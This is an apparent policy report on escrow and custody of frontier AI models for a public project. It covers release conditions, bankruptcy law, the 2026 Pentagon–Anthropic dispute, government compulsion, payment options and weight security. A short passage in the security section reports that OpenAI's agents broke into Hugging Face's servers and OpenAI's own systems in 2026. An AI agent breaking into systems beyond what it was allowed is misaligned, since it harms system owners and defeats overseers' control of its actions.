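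That estimate is optimistic. Iron Mountain may also file for interpleader, a procedure in which someone holding disputed property asks a judge who should get it. A lab that loses might then challenge the ruling.

Escrow London's template sets shorter deadlines. If the supplier fails to support its product, it has 10 working days after a complaint to fix the problem. The customer then sends a sworn notice. If the supplier doesn't object within 10 days, the agent releases the deposit within another 10, for a total of 30. If it does object, either side has 10 days to request arbitration, and both have 10 more to submit documents. The arbitrator could therefore have everything by day 40 and decides without a hearing, but again has no deadline.

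Under the template, the arbitrator decides only whether the default still existed when the supplier objected. This weakness would matter for AI because a lab could cut off the project's access, wait for the sworn notice, restore access on the ninth day, object on the tenth and win. It could do the same the following month.

Agents do not normally judge which side is right in a dispute. The Louisiana agreement frees Iron Mountain from any duty to "inquire into the truth" of what either side tells it. Frank McGinn, a lawyer who works with the company, says in Escode's interview that customers sometimes wrongly expect it to investigate. Once the supplier objects, the agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge.

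So a one-page letter can extend the wait from five weeks to several months. Under the Louisiana agreement, the loser in arbitration pays the winner's legal costs, but that would hardly deter a frontier lab. If the project still depends on the lab's service and pays $350 million a year for it, a delay of four and a half months brings the lab about $131 million in revenue.

Raymond describes an alternative called demand release. The agent hands over the code as soon as the customer states that a condition has occurred, and a supplier that disagrees has to seek a remedy afterwards. This avoids delay by moving the risk to the supplier. Even if a court later ordered a project to delete a lab's training code, a rival's engineers would still remember what they had read, so few labs would accept demand release for the whole deposit.

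### How often releases happen, and what customers do with the code

No public register counts escrow releases, and the available figures come from companies that sell escrow. Escode's *7 myths about software escrow debunked* reports that 0.688% of releases went to arbitration over two decades, but doesn't give the number of releases. If the percentage is exact to three decimal places, the smallest numbers that fit are 3 arbitrations in 436 releases. That would be about 22 releases a year at a large firm, though the true number could be much higher.

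The low share of arbitrations supports the view that releases go smoothly after a supplier collapses, but it is weak evidence about a dispute with a solvent lab. It leaves out customers who never requested a release because they expected a fight, and perhaps also disputes that ended in a settlement or in court. It probably also reflects the kind of supplier involved. More than half of the companies that Escode asked about recent releases had hired programmers from their "defunct software vendor", and a defunct vendor has little reason to object.

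Three customers appear in the firms' accounts, all unnamed:

- A publishing company took over software from a start-up that had run out of money, hired some of its engineers and continued developing the product in-house.
- A healthcare organisation received the code for its information system after another company bought the developer and stopped supporting the product. It was free to maintain the system, retire it or build a new one from the code.
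- A film production company redeployed its special-effects software after the vendor quit. Its contract had required someone to verify the code.

The publisher's case is the most encouraging for a public project, because the company kept improving the software as well as running it. But the company had the software's original engineers, and a project that dismisses a healthy lab would probably have to work without that lab's engineers.

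The webcast also describes a food-service company that had no usable alternative when the vendors of 10 critical applications disappeared, and had to spend an unplanned $15 million to replace them. A seller chose to tell all of these stories, and they don't show how many customers received a deposit and found it useless.

An IDG Research survey of IT decision-makers, cited by Escode, gives a rough idea of how often the underlying problems arise. More than half had bought critical software from a vendor that failed to meet their expectations. Of the reasons given, 35% were serious: the vendor stopped supporting the product, neglected it after a merger or became insolvent. If that percentage refers to the dissatisfied respondents, at least one in six of all those surveyed had experienced such a problem. This figure covers people's whole careers, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that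 a single contract will fail.

### When the lab goes bankrupt

In the US, a bankruptcy filing immediately triggers an automatic stay, which bars others from taking or controlling the bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. If a court treats the deposit as the lab's property, a project that demands it could violate the stay. In a 1987 case that Raymond discusses, a buyer called Codex ended its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier. The court held that Codex should have asked permission first, even if it had a valid reason to end the contract, and ordered it to pay punitive damages.

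This makes the Pentagon's template risky, because the customer must end the contract before asking for the code. If the lab is bankrupt, ending the contract could violate the stay, and it could also terminate the licence the project would later want to keep.

The bankrupt company, or a trustee who runs its affairs, then decides whether to assume (continue) or reject each contract that both sides are still performing. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the decision is normally due within 60 days. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, it can wait until the court confirms a plan, so the project may not know for many months whether it still has a supplier.

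In *Lubrizol* (1985), a federal appeals court held that when a bankrupt firm rejected a licence, the customer lost the right to use the technology and could claim only money from the firm. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. In 2019 the Supreme Court also disagreed with *Lubrizol*'s reasoning, holding in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* that rejection doesn't take back rights the customer already has.

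Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, describes the customer's two choices under section 365(n). The customer can treat the contract as over and claim damages, which usually brings in very little, or it can keep its licence. If it keeps the licence, it must continue paying royalties, even though the supplier no longer has to provide updates or support.

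The customer keeps its rights under the licence and also under "any agreement supplementary to such contract". The Senate report on the bill explains that Congress chose those words with escrow in mind. The escrow agreement is usually separate from the two-party licence, and the agent signs it too. If nothing connected the two documents, a trustee could argue that the law protected only the licence, so both the Louisiana agreement and Escrow London's template declare themselves supplementary to the main contract.

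A project can make a written request before the trustee rejects the contract. The trustee must then either perform the contract or hand over the material it holds, to the extent the agreements provide, and must not interfere with the project's right to get the deposit from the agent. The project's lawyers should have that request ready to send on the day of the filing.

Section 365(n) protects only rights that existed just before the bankruptcy filing, and only material that physically existed by then, so it doesn't cover a checkpoint the lab saves a week later. The definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, which should cover weights and training code that the lab has kept secret, but Westermeier warns that the definition doesn't appear to include foreign copyrights and patents.

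Royalties can also be expensive. In *Prize Frize*, a customer agreed to a licence fee of $1.25 million, mostly in monthly instalments, then stopped paying because it believed the technology was defective. The court ruled that it had to pay the rest if it wanted to keep the licence. A project that paid one combined fee for a model and the lab's work on it might still owe the full amount after the work had stopped. Morgan Lewis recommends listing support fees separately for this reason. Westermeier suggests agreeing in advance on a royalty of 10% to 20% of the old annual maintenance fee. A project that had been paying $250 million a year for maintenance would then owe $25 million to $50 million.

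Lawyers disagree about whether bankruptcy can itself be a release condition. Section 365(e) generally invalidates clauses that change a contract solely because one side has become insolvent. Westermeier believes a clause requiring delivery of the code on bankruptcy is still enforceable. Raymond considers the question open and recommends making release depend on rejection of the licence or a failure to perform. Since there is little case law and a project loses nothing by using Raymond's conditions, it should rely on them and keep a bankruptcy clause only as a backup.

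Even that may not help if the trustee keeps the contract and assigns it to another company. The project would then have a working supplier and get no release, but it might not have chosen that supplier or trust it with a sensitive model. A trustee could also try to sell the model free of the project's rights. In 2003 an appeals court allowed this for a lease of land, and some lawyers fear that the same reasoning could apply to software licences. A customer can ask the court to protect its interest before such a sale, so it needs someone to follow the case.

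English law approaches the problem differently. Pinsent Masons lists the owner's insolvency as a release event in NCC's standard agreements. The UK restricted insolvency-triggered clauses in 2020, but that rule stops suppliers from ending supply to an insolvent customer and doesn't protect an insolvent supplier. A court can still strike down a term designed to put assets beyond creditors' reach, but it is likely to uphold an ordinary commercial arrangement made in good faith.

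England has no equivalent of section 365(n). A liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, and once a company enters administration, its creditors generally need the administrator's consent or the court's permission to start or continue proceedings against it. If the lab had objected to a release a week before entering administration, the arbitration over that objection could be halted. A project with an English lab should therefore obtain a licence that takes effect when the contract is signed, and avoid any release procedure that needs the lab's cooperation after insolvency.

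### Conditions that outsiders can check

Much of the delay comes from disputes over whether an event occurred. Two organisations outside ordinary software escrow have reduced such disputes by choosing events that are easy to observe.

Under ICANN's standard agreement with domain registries, a registry reaches the emergency threshold if the service that directs internet traffic to its names is down for a total of four hours in a week, or if its registration system or public lookup service is down for 24 hours in a week. ICANN can then hand the registry's functions to an emergency operator it has hired in advance. The escrow agent has to make the data available within 24 hours of ICANN's written notice, compared with 25 working days under the Louisiana agreement. A deposit that is missing or fails its checks can also lead to release if the registry doesn't correct it within seven days of a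 warning.

In templates from NCC Group (2021) and ICANN (2017), the registry and the escrow agent sign the agreement, and the agent gives ICANN a certificate confirming its rights as a beneficiary, so ICANN's position is clear from the start. Under the same arrangement, each government in a group could hold enforceable rights without negotiating its own escrow agreement.

Downtime is a less complete measure of failure for a model than for a registry. A registry either returns the right address or doesn't, but a lab could keep its service running and quietly substitute a weaker model. ICANN's emergency operators also need only ordinary servers and a standard set of data, whereas a standby operator for a frontier model would need a reserved computing cluster. Without one, the operator could receive the model within 24 hours but would still have to wait for hardware to run it.

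The KDE Free Qt Foundation's release condition is a failure to publish a free version of Qt, which anyone can check. KDE's representatives break ties on the foundation's board, so the side that needs the release doesn't have to persuade the owner or a neutral agent.

A release of Qt would also be simpler, because the source code of earlier free versions is already public. The foundation mainly has to change the licence, and nobody has to find, decrypt or test hidden files. This is more like government custody with a sealed licence than like escrow. But the 12 months that Qt's owner can delay would be too long for an AI model.

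Neither example shows how a solvent lab would behave. The foundation has never had to use its right, and a registry can hardly dispute that it has been offline for a day. Still, both examples suggest that a contract's release conditions should be events that a lab would find hard to dispute.

### Draft conditions for a public project

The six conditions below apply that principle as far as possible. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

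| Event | Draft condition | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The contract ends for any reason, including expiry | The project's notice |
| Refusal of service | The model is down for 24 hours in a week or 40 in a month, or the lab blocks a use the contract permits | Automatic test queries from three sites, or an expert's ruling on a blocked use |
| Missed deposit | An update is 10 days late and doesn't arrive within 7 days of a warning | The agent's log |
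| Failed verification | The deposit fails the same listed test twice, 30 days apart | The tester's report |
| Security breach | An outsider steals the weights, or the lab hides an intrusion for more than 72 hours | A finding by an agreed auditor |
| Government vote | Two-thirds of member governments vote for release | A signed record of the vote |

**Termination for any reason** is the only condition that lets a project replace a lab just because it prefers another one. The project could abuse it by hiring a lab, waiting for the first full checkpoint, then cancelling and giving everything to a cheaper rival. A termination fee of perhaps $400 million in the first year, falling to $100 million by the fourth, would discourage this. The lab's best response to a termination would be to claim that it was invalid, so the contract should make the notice itself the release event and leave any dispute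 over validity to a later claim for damages. During a US bankruptcy, the project may not be free to end the contract, so it could not rely on this condition.

**Refusal of service** needs a monthly limit on outages as well as a weekly one. Under the weekly limit alone, a lab could switch the model off for 23 hours every week, almost 50 days a year, without consequences. The project could also cheat by flooding the service with queries until it failed, so the tests should ignore outages that occur while traffic is above an agreed level. Blocked uses are more difficult because a government could ask for something the contract forbids and call the refusal a breach. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests how quickly such a disagreement can become serious. An expert would have to rule on those cases, which makes this half of the condition slower.

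A **missed deposit** is easy to prove, but the project would receive out-of-date material because the latest update is missing. The lab could also avoid release by sending useless files on time. The project, in turn, might change the required file format the day before an update was due and then claim that the update was late. The agent's log should therefore record when the lab first tried to send the files, and the format should be fixed for a year at a time. Withholding payment until the update arrives would usually do more good than release, which is a last resort here.

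The same applies to a **failed verification**, since release would give the project a deposit that has just failed a test. The condition is useful mainly as a threat to expose whatever the deposit does contain. A project that wanted the lab's secrets could choose an impossible test or pressure the tester, so the contract should list the tests and have both sides appoint the tester. The lab might send engineers to help the deposit pass, which would hide the gap the test was meant to find. The better remedy is a right to send the tester into the lab to copy the missing files.

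A **security breach** is the most dangerous of the six release conditions. If any theft triggered release, a lab would have a strong reason to hide one, which is why the draft punishes concealment. A member government's intelligence service could also break into the lab to trigger release. And releasing the deposit right after a theft would put another copy into circulation before anyone knew how the thieves got in. A project should probably drop the breach itself as a release condition and instead require the lab to move the model to a safer site.

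A **vote of member governments** covers events that nobody foresaw. In a project with nine members, six votes would release the deposit and four could block it. A lab's home government might find three allies and protect the lab whatever it had done. A majority might also vote to take the model for a purpose that the other members and the lab had refused to support. The contract should limit votes to stated grounds, set a deadline of perhaps 14 days and require compensation for the lab if it has not broken the contract. Members could divide the decryption keys so that no government can act alone, but in practice that would also let a minority block release.

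The hardest choice is how much to release while the lab is still objecting. Raymond quotes model terms, published by an American Bar Association committee in 1992, that allow release "temporarily or permanently". A public project could use that distinction by first giving a standby operator just the weights, serving code and safety classifiers, with permission only to run the model. The training code, data pipeline and full checkpoint would stay in escrow until an arbitrator had ruled.

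For an outage, the first stage could take about a week. The agent would notify the lab on day 1, and the lab would have until day 4 to show that the measurements were wrong. An expert named in the contract would decide by day 6, and the standby operator would receive the files on day 7. The arbitrator would have another 45 days to rule on the rest. If the lab won, the operator would shut down its copy and the project would pay an agreed sum. The lab would still have risked losing control of its weights for about six weeks, but its training methods would not have been exposed.

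## Whether developers would agree, and what a government can compel

Release conditions help only if a lab signs the contract that contains them, and a lab has good reasons to refuse. Its weights are the product it sells to its other customers, and it will use its training methods to make the next one. If either reaches a rival, the damage is permanent, because a court can order the rival to delete its copy but nobody can prove that the rival didn't keep another.

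A deposit can be a bad deal for the lab even when the risk of a leak is small. Suppose the lab's commercial business is worth $200 billion, and a leak of its current weights and training code would destroy a tenth of that. If a deposit raises the chance of a leak by one percentage point, it costs the lab $200 million in expected losses, perhaps more than its profit on the whole contract. If better security cuts the added risk to a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss falls to $20 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a project could lower the price more by improving security than by negotiating the fee.

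The lab would also lose control over how people use the model. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the public may still blame the lab for the results.

Software companies have complained for years that broad government claims to intellectual property drive commercial firms away. *The Military's Insistence on Owning Commercial Intellectual Property is Limiting Innovation* (Sankar, Dohrman and Zimmerman, 2024) argues that a company facing such claims either declines the work or makes a special version for the government. That version stops improving once it is delivered, while commercial customers get the new features. An AI lab could similarly train a separate model for the project without using its best methods, which would leave the project with a complete deposit of an inferior model.

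They also argue that proprietary interfaces, not secret code, make suppliers hard to replace, so the government should insist on open interfaces and the right to export its own data. They cite the F-35, where the government faced a $500 million bill to have Lockheed Martin export data the government already had rights to. But that example also supports ordering delivery of the data at the start, when it would probably have cost less.

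Two of the three authors work for Palantir and the third runs another defence software firm, an interest they acknowledge. They don't say how many companies have turned down government work over data rights. They would still give the government broad rights in material outside the core product, including interfaces and derivative models. A lab might similarly give up the adapters and fine-tuning data it made for the project but refuse to hand over its base model.

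### What a US buyer may ask for

The Department of Defense's guidebook says that officials can't require a bidder to grant the government more than the standard rights to win a contract. For privately developed software, those are usually only restricted rights, so a US project under these rules couldn't reject a lab simply for refusing to license its base model to a rival.

The project can reward a lab that offers to do so. Suppose one lab bids $1 billion and includes a working copy that a successor may use, while another bids $900 million and offers no copy. The project estimates a 25% chance that it will have to replace its lab, and a $600 million loss if it does so without a copy. This adds an expected cost of $150 million to the second bid, bringing it to $1.05 billion, so the first lab wins by $50 million. Officials call this evaluation credit. The project should publish its method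 before the labs bid, so they know what the extra rights are worth.

A priced option works similarly. The project asks each bidder to name a price for the extra rights and can count that price when it compares bids. A lab that doesn't want to sell can name a very high price, but its bid will then look expensive beside its competitors' bids.

The two sides can also negotiate a licence outside the standard categories. A lab that would never accept unlimited rights might let a successor train the model for the project but not sell it to anyone else. According to the guidebook, such licences are most effective early in a programme, when competition is more likely. Before the award, a lab that refuses may lose the work to another lab. Afterwards, the project depends on the lab it chose, as the Army found when it tried to buy data for its armoured Humvees. If only one lab can do the work, none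 of these methods gives the project much leverage.

US contract law gives the government one protection that doesn't require an escrow deposit. Trope explains that a contractor under the ordinary procurement rules must keep performing while a dispute is pending, which commercial contracts seldom require. The government therefore has time to find a replacement, but the duty doesn't oblige a lab to accept another contract. After more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the Pentagon's Maven platform, Google continued with the contract but didn't seek the next one.

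### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented case of a government trying to change an AI lab's terms after coming to depend on the lab. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

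In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance laws weren't written with AI in mind. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

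The threats began in February. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that Anthropic would "pay a price" for it. On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new wording. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's other suppliers, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

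Amodei refused on February 26, though he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence work.

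The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

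Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the measures before her while the case was pending. On August 27, she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she struck down one designation and also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

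The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges' view that financial harm to one company mattered less than how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology" during a war. MeriTalk reports that the split rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

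On September 25, the same court upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority applied a broader 2018 law. In the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk if it might manipulate a product to deny some function, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing a contract's limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking designation.

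On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* takes the opposing view that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

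Both arguments favour settling the permitted uses before a lab starts work. The dispute may also lead labs to want more protection before they agree to custody, because they could face such penalties for refusing a later demand. But Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that rival firms still signed agreements under which the Pentagon seems to face fewer restrictions.

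### How hard Claude was to replace

In February, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was simple. But the Pentagon also had to disconnect Claude from each system that used it and put the replacement through security reviews. Users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes had to learn those of the new model.

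Pentagon users told Capacity that the work could take up to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that, by March 17, the department's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. According to Air Force Times (2026), some users stalled, and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute ended.

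The move went faster than those users feared, and about 90% was complete after six months. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the government platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox. The comparison is therefore little evidence about the replacement models. In late October, Toh and Mullins still considered it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute.

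### Whether a deposit would have helped

The Pentagon already had part of what a deposit provides. According to Lin's ruling, it was undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model after supplying it to the department or a contractor. The Pentagon could therefore have kept running Claude at the first level of use for as long as its machines and permission lasted. It lacked permission for the two prohibited uses and had no way to make newer versions.

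A standard licence on release wouldn't have given the permission, because it covers only the uses that the customer had already contracted for. The usual release conditions wouldn't have applied either. Anthropic was solvent, still supported its product, hadn't changed hands and had offered to help with the move, and refusing new terms isn't a breach of existing ones. Of the conditions drafted for a public project, only termination for any reason would have applied, and only once the Pentagon had ended its agreement.

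A complete deposit could have helped with newer versions. The appeals court's majority observed that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and it saw a risk in Anthropic's control over the training of each new version. Another lab could have taken over that training if it had a full checkpoint, the training code and the data pipeline. But Anthropic would have had to give its most valuable secrets to a direct competitor during a public feud, and that competitor already had a comparable model. The Pentagon also wanted Claude out of its systems altogether. A deposit would be far more useful to a project whose lab abandons a model that nobody else can supply.

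### Taking a model without consent

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, is a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse such an order if it is for a product the company doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A lab could make this argument about its training code and full checkpoints, but would have more trouble making it about weights it had already delivered to government networks.

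A company may also refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms, though a president could try to change the rules. The Act once let the government requisition property too, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them, so they would be a poor basis for a ten-year project.

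The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that a trade secret can be property and that its owner loses that property once others learn the secret, which is very close to the labs' objection.

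The result depended on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark their data as secret and the law guaranteed its confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking that required payment. After 1978, the law specified in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data, so a company that submitted data on those terms had no claim. A public project should therefore state who may eventually see a deposit before the lab hands it over. If the project promises to keep the deposit sealed and later reveals any of it, the project may have to pay for what it revealed.

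If the government took a lab's secrets, it could owe enormous compensation, because US courts measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Giving a rival the methods behind a $200 billion business could cost the government far more than negotiating a licence. Officials also need authority from Congress to take property. The general federal condemnation law covers real estate, so taking a lab's secrets would probably require a new statute.

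A government that already has a copy is in a stronger position. Under another federal law, the owner of a copyright can claim money but can't stop the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using the work. This could let a successor use the lab's training code while a court decided how much the owner was owed. But the law doesn't cover trade secrets, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights.

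Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more direct power in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and let it demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, that would include a model with a trillion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens, which would need 1.8 × 10^26.

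The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The bill is designed for evaluating risks, so it wouldn't automatically let a department run the model as a public service or pass it to a successor. A lab could also claim compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to give up part of their crop in order to sell the rest. The Supreme Court distinguished their case from Monsanto's, holding that selling raisins wasn't a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. A lab would argue that the same is true of selling AI.

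Compulsion also works badly for the upper levels of use. An official can seize a disk, but a successor may need the lab's engineers to explain its contents, and the engineers would have little reason to volunteer information.

### Trade agreements

A government that tries to force a foreign lab to hand over its code may also break a trade agreement. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each member country from requiring a company from another member to hand over its source code as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. Training code clearly falls under the ban, but weights are a harder case because no programmer wrote them. A regulator can still demand code for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure.

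The agreement's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so its source-code clause wouldn't stop Canada from hiring a US lab under a contract that requires the lab to deposit its code. The clause would apply if Canada required every lab selling AI to Canadians to deposit its code. It doesn't protect a US lab from its own government.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Japan, Canada and the UK, has a similar ban that also excludes procurement. It also allows companies to agree to provide source code in commercially negotiated contracts. So neither agreement prevents a public project from paying a developer for a deposit.

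### What labs have accepted so far

Anthropic has supplied Claude to classified networks and OpenAI has installed a model at Los Alamos, which shows that labs will sometimes let weights run on machines they don't control. This weakens their objection to depositing weights, but not training code, which neither lab had to hand over.

Labs have also let governments test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this with a US government institute in 2024. In 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by Lin's court, the National Security Agency and NASA started using it in April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a security risk. Such access gives a government much less control than custody would, because the testers could not run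 the model if the lab withdrew it.

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. An international project with a US lab would need to know about any such restriction before signing, because it could block a deposit the lab was willing to make.

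### Ways to pay

A project could pay for custody in any of three ways.

| Method | When the project pays | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit fee | Each year, whether or not it uses the deposit | The lab earns the same for a poor deposit unless payment depends on tests |
| Price on release | Mostly when it takes the deposit | The project may not have the money in its budget that year |
| Public funding | While the lab develops the model | The project pays for the whole model and may still lack rights in the lab's older code |

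Suppose a lab offers the project two options. The first is a fee of $40 million a year for five years, or $200 million in total. The second is $10 million a year for the same five years, plus $600 million on release. If the chance of release is 25%, both options cost the project $200 million on average.

The better choice depends on how likely each side thinks release is. If the project puts the chance at 40% and the lab at 10%, both should prefer the annual fee, because the project expects to save $90 million compared with paying on release and the lab expects to earn $90 million more. If their estimates are the other way round, both should prefer the price on release. A lab confident that the project will never dismiss it should therefore be willing to sell the deposit for a moderate annual fee.

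A price on release also affects how both sides behave. If the project must pay $600 million, it will hesitate to take the deposit even when it has good reason to, so its threat to take it is less convincing. If the price is more than the lab expects to lose from a release, the lab might provoke one. In a bankruptcy, though, the money would give the lab's creditors a reason to support release. The contract could set a high price for when the project merely prefers another lab and a much lower one for when the lab has broken its obligations.

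Public funding deals with the labs' objection most directly, because the lab would be handing over something the project had paid it to make. But the unlimited rights that normally come with full funding don't cover the lab's existing training code, so the project would still have to buy a licence to use it. Alternatively, the lab could write separate code for the project, but this would cost more and probably produce worse results. Letting the lab sell the finished model commercially would reduce what the project pays, but the lab would then have the same reasons as before to keep the weights from a rival.

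A project that can't afford to fund the whole model could pay separately for the parts of a deposit. An annual fee, due only after each set of weights passes its tests, would suit the weights, which labs have already shown some willingness to supply. For the training code and data pipeline, a payment due only on release would probably be easier to agree on, because the project would pay for the lab's most valuable secrets only if the lab had to hand them over.

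## Keeping a second copy secure and controlling its use

The lab has to trust whoever keeps the deposit, no matter how much a project pays for it. Critics of custody argue that every extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from, and that a government with a working copy may use it in ways the lab has forbidden or partner governments never agreed to.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. Both seem to have leaked through people who had legitimate copies. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the lab's models. RAND warns that even comprehensive security fails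 if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the lab's copy. Adding a second copy with a 2% chance of theft raises the yearly chance of at least one theft to about 7%. A badly guarded second copy with a 10% chance would raise it to 14.5%.

Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect the company's limits on Claude. In a project with several governments, the partners would have to trust the government hosting the copy not to misuse it, for example by using a model built for public services to spy on them.

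Defenders of custody reply that a lab that is the sole holder also has both problems. The Department of Justice reports that a jury found former Google engineer Ding guilty of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. According to *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities, but an unauthorised group soon gained access anyway (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a contractor's systems, so the group apparently used the model without stealing the weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own systems in 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI had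 missed earlier warning signs, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

A lab can misuse its own model too, and so can a home government that controls the lab. The objection about theft still stands, because a second copy adds to the lab's risk instead of replacing it. Leasing the training cluster, which would also make a takeover easier, avoids the extra risk because the project and the lab then share one copy, and each can watch how the other uses it.

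### What protecting weights requires

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. The top three levels also require independent layers of security, so that a single flaw doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specified |
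| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

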